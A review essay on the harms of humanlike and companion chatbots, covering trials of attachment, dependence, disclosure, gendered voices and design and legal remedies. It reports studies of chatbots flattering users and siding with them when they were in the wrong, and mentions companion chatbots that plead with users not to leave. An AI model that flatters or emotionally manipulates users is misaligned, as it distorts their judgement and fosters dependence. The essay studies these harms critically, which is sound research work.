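Posts like those Laestadius and colleagues read can show that a harm happens and what it feels like, but not how common it is, because people choose what to post. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that were purely role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours that earlier research had linked to dependence. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and observable harm appeared in 10.5%.

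The larger figure is a poor measure of dependence. The two most common behaviours were sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, such as by asking it for a story about its "life as a spy". Stronger signs were rare. Five transcripts contained a statement that the user had no need to talk to other people, and one showed a compulsive return to the chatbot. Five transcripts accounted for 61% of the user messages showing any of the behaviours, so the most intense cases seem to involve very few people. Transcripts also don't record what happens outside the chat, such as lost sleep or cancelled plans.

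Surveys can cover life outside the chat. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. But a one-time survey can't show whether chatbot companionship makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek it out. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start confided in them more a year later and used them more for companionship. People who were more engaged at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those with less in-person contact had lower well-being.

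Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, meaning that chatbots replace human company and well-being suffers. Their results are compatible with displacement but only weakly support it. They measured current chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the pattern could equally come from people whose friendships had faded for other reasons and who then turned to a chatbot. Engagement at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later, and the indirect associations were tiny, at about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

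### Randomised trials of attachment

A randomised trial avoids this ambiguity because chance decides who gets which chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition, but this is again only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it. A human voice is one of the most obvious humanlike cues, so the lack of a significant effect on dependence counts against the simple argument that humanlike cues make people more dependent.

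Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, compared five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They made these versions by altering the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes a model's output towards or away from a trait. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each had a short conversation every weekday with a randomly assigned version.

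The relationship-seeking versions made participants 6 points sadder at the end of conversations than the relationship-avoiding ones did, on a 100-point scale, and made them feel 10 points more connected and understood. Participants also became slightly more comfortable sharing personal information and more interested in having an AI companion in future. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

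Kirk and colleagues used ratings from over a month to classify 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They treat this pattern as a sign that dependence is forming, though it is not a diagnosis. They estimate that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

The trial is strong evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment, but it found no sign that attachment harmed people on average within a month. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an average benefit or harm much larger than 0.05 standard deviations.

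Attachment peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version and fell when the chatbot became more effusive. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly below that peak. People assigned to discuss emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people assigned to discuss politics, while relationship-seeking behaviour raised reliance by only 2.7 points. A plain chatbot used for emotional support may therefore encourage more reliance than a friendly one used for other things.

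The results of the two trials may be consistent. Fang and colleagues changed the medium and the topic, whereas Kirk and colleagues changed whether the chatbot seemed to want a relationship, which one would expect to matter most for attachment. But Kirk and colleagues' treatment combined humanlike cues, such as humour and claims of lived experience, with acts such as showing interest in the user and gradually "opening up", so their trial can't show whether removing the phrase "I feel" would change anything.

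### Flattery, friendliness and disclosure

People may also return to a chatbot because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

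In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of ordinary flattery, because the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The effect of a neutral adviser would probably fall between the two. Intending to use a chatbot again is also much weaker than the dependence mentioned in the paper's title.

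A second experiment, in which 804 people read about hypothetical conflicts, varied the chatbot's friendliness separately from its flattery. The harm came from the chatbot's agreement, regardless of its tone. Rewriting the replies in the tone of a close friend had a modest effect on how moral people thought the chatbot was, but did not change how they judged the conflict.

The evidence on disclosure is more mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which anthropomorphised agents led people to disclose more data and comply more with requests. Yet in the trial by Fang and colleagues, people disclosed more by text than by voice, perhaps because typing is more private. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) drew on three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which people answered personal questions from a human, a humanoid robot and a smart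 speaker. These questioners differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate what makes people disclose more. Ferrario and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein in which humanlike cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on average on users' social responses, a broad category that includes rapport, trust and behaviour, though some cues may have no effect.

### The case for companion chatbots

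Companion chatbots can benefit their users. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, largely because users felt heard. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit these systems with reducing suicidal thoughts. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that people value chatbots for being accessible and nonjudgmental. Easy disclosure is a privacy risk, but it is also a benefit, because people who can't bring themselves to tell anyone about a problem rarely get help with it. Some uses have little to do with attachment. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), 59% of 2,110 Character.AI users under 18 reported creating at least one character, which suggests that many young people treat the service partly as a creative hobby.

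A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants. Participants also preferred moderately relationship-seeking chatbots to cold ones. Such preferences are limited evidence of benefit, because the one in this trial shrank with use, and people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred flattery that made them less willing to apologise. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) collected 4,076 survey responses and found that only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, even among heavy users.

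Without a chatbot, an isolated person may have no one to talk to. The trial by Kirk and colleagues can't show whether a chatbot leaves such a person better off, because they recruited from the general population and gave every participant a chatbot.

Average results can also hide rare but severe harms. In the lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrew from offline activities and then died by suicide. These allegations are not court findings and don't establish that the chatbot caused his death. But a month-long trial that monitored adults for their safety can't rule out such a case.

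### Gender, abuse and accents

Some harms described in *Mirages* require neither trust nor attachment. For example, someone who distrusts an assistant and rarely uses it could still absorb gender stereotypes from it. Many assistants in a secretary's role have had female names and voices. A 2019 UNESCO report argued that this teaches people to expect deference from women and to associate women with the mistakes of software that mostly men designed.

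People readily assign a gender to machines, even to Q, a voice designed to be genderless. Users also abuse assistants verbally, often with gendered slurs, and a 2018 study by Cercas Curry and Rieser found that systems responded submissively, which might encourage more abuse. It is less clear whether how people treat an assistant affects how they treat women, and Akbulut and colleagues write that this still needs research.

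Most synthetic voices imitate the local standard accent, which Abercrombie and colleagues think reinforces the idea that prestigious speech is correct speech. Speech recognition also makes more errors with other varieties of English, so their speakers have to change how they talk or give up on the system. Abercrombie and colleagues cite experimental work for both the errors and the adjustment. Removing humanlike cues wouldn't prevent these errors, because a machine with no personality could still misrecognise a Scottish accent. Offering more accents could also let companies exploit people's tendency to trust members of their own group.

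It is unclear how far newer voice systems change this. By 2023, some companies had begun offering more varied voices and had stopped defaulting to female ones, although gender-ambiguous voices remained almost non-existent. The evidence in *Mirages* comes largely from older assistants with scripted replies, whereas language models can respond to abuse without a scripted apology. Fang and colleagues used modern voices, and in an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent. They present this as a hypothesis for controlled studies to test. If those studies confirm it, the gender of a voice would matter for attachment as well as for stereotypes.

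## Ways to reduce the harms, and whether they work

Users may find a chatbot less human once it stops writing "I feel" but still accept just as many of its mistakes. Freire and colleagues therefore argue that designers should judge a remedy by the harm it prevents, as well as by how much less human it makes the system seem. Little research meets that standard. Ferrario and colleagues found few empirical studies that connect the measured effects of humanlike cues to concrete design advice.

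### Taking cues out of the output

Abercrombie and colleagues advise developers to leave out humanlike cues that a system doesn't need, whether a designer added them or they came from the training data. They don't list banned words because they think no such list could be complete. They also want developers to reconsider their goals. Engineers usually judge a synthetic voice by how natural it sounds, for example, so improving a voice by that measure makes the system more humanlike. They suggest an alternative from earlier research, which is to adjust the voice's pitch until listeners can tell it isn't a person's.

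DeepMind had already tried to restrict humanlike output in Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. Its developers wrote rules against claiming feelings, opinions, a body or a life history, and against building a relationship with the user. They trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model's outputs, and penalised those that broke the rules. Such rules mainly catch false claims. The chatbot reply about sunshine in *Mirages* contains no claim to a body or feelings but still reads like a person talking.

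In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider range of changes. They found 11 papers that proposed changes to a system's output, but only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human. They then asked 350 people in the United States to rewrite chatbot replies to be less humanlike, and combined the results into 28 types of edit. Participants cut "I", "we" and expressions of sympathy. Some also cut advice, follow-up questions and details the user hadn't asked for. Others corrected spelling and arithmetic, because mistakes seemed human to them.

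That last edit suggests a risk that people who associate mistakes with humans will expect a more mechanical chatbot to make fewer of them, and will check it less. Other edits failed. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI" in those years, which still gave the chatbot a life story. The study collected people's intuitions about what sounds human and did not test whether readers treated the edited replies differently.

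To reduce humanlike language systematically, developers need a way to measure it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, calculated a score using GPT-2, an early language model:

score = log [ P("He said" or "She said" + text) / P("It said" + text) ]

Here P is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the words. A positive score means the text fits better after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said". For example, "Hello!" has a positive score, while a string of computer code would have a negative one.

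The researchers applied the score to large collections of replies that people had compared in pairs. On average, people preferred the less humanlike reply, though the largest gap was only about 4%. For greetings, they preferred the more humanlike one. The researchers then picked 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less humanlike reply and used them to retrain a small version of Meta's Llama.

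The retrained model sounded less humanlike. When people compared its replies with the original model's on 500 prompts, they preferred the new reply 40% of the time and the old one 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some missed the friendliness, while others liked the shorter answers or disliked a machine that claimed to be sorry.

A developer can therefore make individual replies less humanlike without putting off most users. Whether this improves performance is less clear. The retrained model scored higher than the original on a standard benchmark, but in one of the benchmark's mathematics sections, the word "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A model trained to avoid "I" could score higher there without being better at mathematics.

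*HumT DumT* did not measure overreliance or attachment. The best evidence that changing a chatbot's output reduces attachment is a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people felt less connected to chatbots that avoided seeking a relationship. People also left sooner when a companion chatbot answered their goodbye with a plain farewell. The word "I" seems to matter less. In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, cited by Freire and colleagues, replacing "the system" with "I" did not make a chatbot seem more humanlike overall. A developer worried about attachment would do better to start by cutting expressions of need and affection than by changing pronouns.

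### The hedging problem

Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" are useful warnings, but they also make a system seem more human. A developer who wants to reduce both overreliance and human-likeness may therefore have to prioritize one over the other.

People disagree about whether expressing uncertainty makes a chatbot seem more or less human. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, participants deleted "maybe" from statements of fact because doubt seemed to require a mind, but added hedges to statements of opinion so that the chatbot wouldn't seem to hold a view. One person found a reply humanlike even though it gave its confidence as a percentage. Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024), in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, point out that hedging can seem like human equivocation in one context and machinelike objectivity in another.

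*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, describes a 2024 experiment in which Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested two ways for an AI to express uncertainty. Participants looked for medical information with an AI search engine whose wrong answers came with either a first-person expression of uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but...") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but..."). The first-person wording made participants less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. The impersonal wording had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

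This doesn't prove that the first-person wording works better, since the difference between a significant and a non-significant result may not itself be significant. But it is a reason not to ban "I" entirely, because a developer who removed the first-person wording to make the system less humanlike might also remove a useful safeguard.

The safeguard works only if the chatbot hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it hedges at random, users will reject good answers along with bad ones. Freire and colleagues warn that a model's stated confidence is not a calibrated estimate, so it may not match how often the model is right. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted a model's explanations to match its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between how confident users were and how accurate the model was. Developers can improve the match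 between a chatbot's stated confidence and its accuracy whichever pronoun it uses.

### Changing how people describe the system

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that the words people use about a system may influence users more than the words it outputs. They advise researchers and companies to avoid describing software as if it were a person. Freire and colleagues give the examples of saying that a system "processes" a query instead of "understands" it, and saying "the output contained an error" instead of calling the error a hallucination.

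For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 US adults in November 2024 to watch no video or one of three short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far such models have 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The average rating was 2.76 among those who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The companion group attributed more thought and emotion to the models, but not more bodily experience.

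The machine and tool videos made no detectable difference to these beliefs. Avoiding companion language may keep a description from strengthening them, but calling a chatbot a machine does not seem to undo what people already believe. Trust in language models was also higher after the tool video than after the companion video (4.77 against 4.31 out of seven). This is the opposite of what step 2 of the argument implies, and it fits the suspicion that people expect tools to be reliable.

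In August 2025, the researchers showed the same videos to 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with the help of prewritten AI answers. The companion video again raised belief that AI has mental capacities. But participants agreed with about 75% of the AI's answers whichever video they had watched.

The machine video made people less likely to agree with answers that contradicted themselves. Those who had watched it agreed with 57% of such answers, compared with 62% across all groups. This suggests that they read more closely, but not necessarily that they made fewer mistakes, because half of the contradictory answers reached the right conclusion. The researchers measured these effects immediately after a single video, whereas people hear conflicting descriptions of AI for years.

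Longer instruction may not make a system seem less human either. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which students spent a week in workshops learning to program Alexa. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent, felt closer to it, and saw it as no less human than before. Courses that teach how these systems work may need to address the feeling of closeness directly.

### Telling users, and making them pause

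Akbulut and colleagues report near-consensus that an AI system should tell users that it is an AI. Their main reason is autonomy, because people can't decide freely how to treat a conversation partner if they don't know what it is. They also expect disclosure to reduce overreliance, citing an experiment by Karinshak and colleagues in which people were less willing to endorse health messages labelled as written by AI.

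That experiment is weak evidence that disclosure reduces overreliance. The messages promoted vaccination, so the label may have led people to reject sound advice. Readers of an unlabelled message may also assume that a person wrote it, whereas someone who opens a chatbot app usually knows it is AI. Participants in the trials of trust and attachment generally knew that they were talking to AI, and some still became attached or accepted false answers. Disclosure can prevent people from mistaking a machine for a human, but much of the harm discussed here doesn't depend on that mistake.

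The wording of a disclosure can also undermine it. Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's statement that happiness is different for "an AI like me" than for a person. The statement correctly identifies the system as an AI, but also implies that there is someone there who has thought about happiness.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, as summarised by Freire and colleagues, has suggested stronger ways to break the illusion. Before they start, users could get a short introduction to how humanlike cues may affect them. An app could regularly invite users to change the chatbot's personality settings, as in a role-playing game, so that they notice that someone constructed the character. Or the chatbot could break character from time to time to remind users that it is an AI.

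Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human may hurt users who are already distressed. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else may already know it isn't human. A reminder gives that person no new information, but it may bring their isolation to mind while they are distressed. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not test this in a trial, and the size of the risk is unknown. A trial could randomly assign lonely users to receive reminders at different intervals and record their mood and whether they sought help from other people.

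Warnings about accuracy have a similar weakness. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For instance, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped them detect errors in three tasks. Links to sources also helped, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

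Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Akbulut and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", which can be as simple as a delay before the AI's advice appears. They draw on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people made decisions about nutrition with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's suggestions. But participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that competes on convenience has little reason to adopt such a feature.

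Unlike removing humanlike cues, adding delays, sources and specific warnings can also help people who rely too much on a plain chatbot to save effort, because the effect of these measures doesn't depend on anthropomorphism. They do much less to reduce attachment, since a lonely user isn't making a decision that a few seconds' thought would improve.

### Testing early and removing cues late

Akbulut and colleagues recommend that developers weigh the benefits of each humanlike feature against the likelihood and severity of harm before building it. They doubt that one standard procedure could suit every product. They leave open whether harms should count for more than benefits, and whether the possibility of very severe harm should rule out a feature. As a result, two developers could follow this advice conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about the same humanlike voice.

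Trials in a controlled setting before release would give developers evidence for choosing safeguards. If an assistant's friendly manner leads people to reveal too much, developers can strengthen privacy protections. If that manner could make people dependent, they can set up a way to refer users in danger to human professionals. Both measures limit the harm while keeping the assistant friendly.

Early tests can reveal warning signs. Freire and colleagues report that when OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice mode, its researchers noticed users saying things such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI publicly acknowledged that a humanlike voice could encourage emotional attachment. But such remarks don't show how often attachment leads to harm. A short test of a companion app could easily miss serious harm to a few users, so developers also have to monitor products after release.

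Removing a humanlike cue from a system people already use can itself cause harm. In 2023, Replika's developers introduced safety measures that made its companions treat users with less familiarity. Companions that had been warm and empathetic gave callous and dismissive replies. Users reported feeling "heartbroken" and compared the experience to losing a loved one.

Akbulut and colleagues take this account from a press report, which can show that some users grieved but not how many. The cause of their grief is also uncertain, because they lost a familiar companion and also met sudden coldness where there had been kindness. A gentler change might have hurt less. Akbulut and colleagues recommend that developers explain such changes openly and involve users in planning them. Even so, removing a cue does more harm when more people are attached to it, which is a strong reason for caution before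 release.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly responded with disclosure rules. A 2018 California law prohibited bots from misleading people about their artificial identity in order to sell something or influence an election. Freire and colleagues describe three broader or more recent sets of rules.

| Rule | Systems covered | When users must learn that they face an AI |
|---|---|---|
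| EU AI Act | AI systems that interact directly with people | At the start, unless it is already clear from the context |
| New York's companion law | AI companions | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours of continued use |
| California's companion law | Companion chatbots | When a person could be misled into believing the chatbot is human, with recurring notices for minors |

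The EU rule covers the most systems but requires the fewest repeat disclosures. New York's reminders go to adults who may have known all along that they were talking to an AI, so the objection from Laestadius and Campos-Castillo applies most strongly there. California requires its general notice only when a person could be misled, which is closer to the problem that disclosure can solve.

Notices appeal to regulators because anyone can check whether one appeared, while it is much harder to show that a chatbot exploited someone's affection. But the practices that exploit attachment most can continue even when a notice is accurate. A companion chatbot that pleads with users not to leave is just as manipulative if it has identified itself as an AI. Freire and colleagues therefore want regulators to look at engagement practices and the incentives behind them as well.

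Liability for a chatbot's misleading statements gives a company a reason to make the chatbot accurate, however human or mechanical it sounds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own misleading statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website.

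### Reducing cues by default or judging by context

The two founding papers differ less than their tone suggests. Abercrombie and colleagues object to "gratuitous" humanlike cues but accept that context matters. They see little harm in someone shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner, and much more in a chatbot sold as empathetic or all-knowing. Their practical disagreement with the other paper is about what developers should do when they don't know whether a cue is harmful.

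The best reason to leave out humanlike cues is that developers are poorly placed to judge when to include them. Ferrario and colleagues point out that humanlike design can serve a company's interest in keeping users engaged, while users and institutions bear the harm. A company that decides case by case therefore has a conflict of interest. Judging by the preferences in *HumT DumT*, users also seem to lose little in ordinary question answering when the cues are left out, and leaving them out avoids the grief that Replika's users felt when familiar behaviour disappeared.

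The best reason to judge by context is that the same humanlike cue can protect one person and harm another. A first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure", may stop someone from acting on bad medical advice. A conversational manner may help people who find formal interfaces intimidating. Some of the ethicists whom Ferrario and colleagues reviewed argue that humanlike chatbots can support autonomy, inclusion and recovery from trauma. Avoiding humanlike design by default would remove these benefits along with the risks, and there is little evidence that it would reduce overreliance.

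The case for removing humanlike cues is stronger for some cues than for others. A general-purpose assistant loses little if it never claims to be lonely or to need the user to stay. Such claims don't help it answer a question or plan a trip, and the trials give some reason to expect that seeking a relationship increases attachment. Hedges and ordinary politeness are useful, so removing them needs better evidence than a rating of how human they sound. Companion apps are the hardest case because users come for the relationship, and removing it by default would amount to deciding whether such products should exist.
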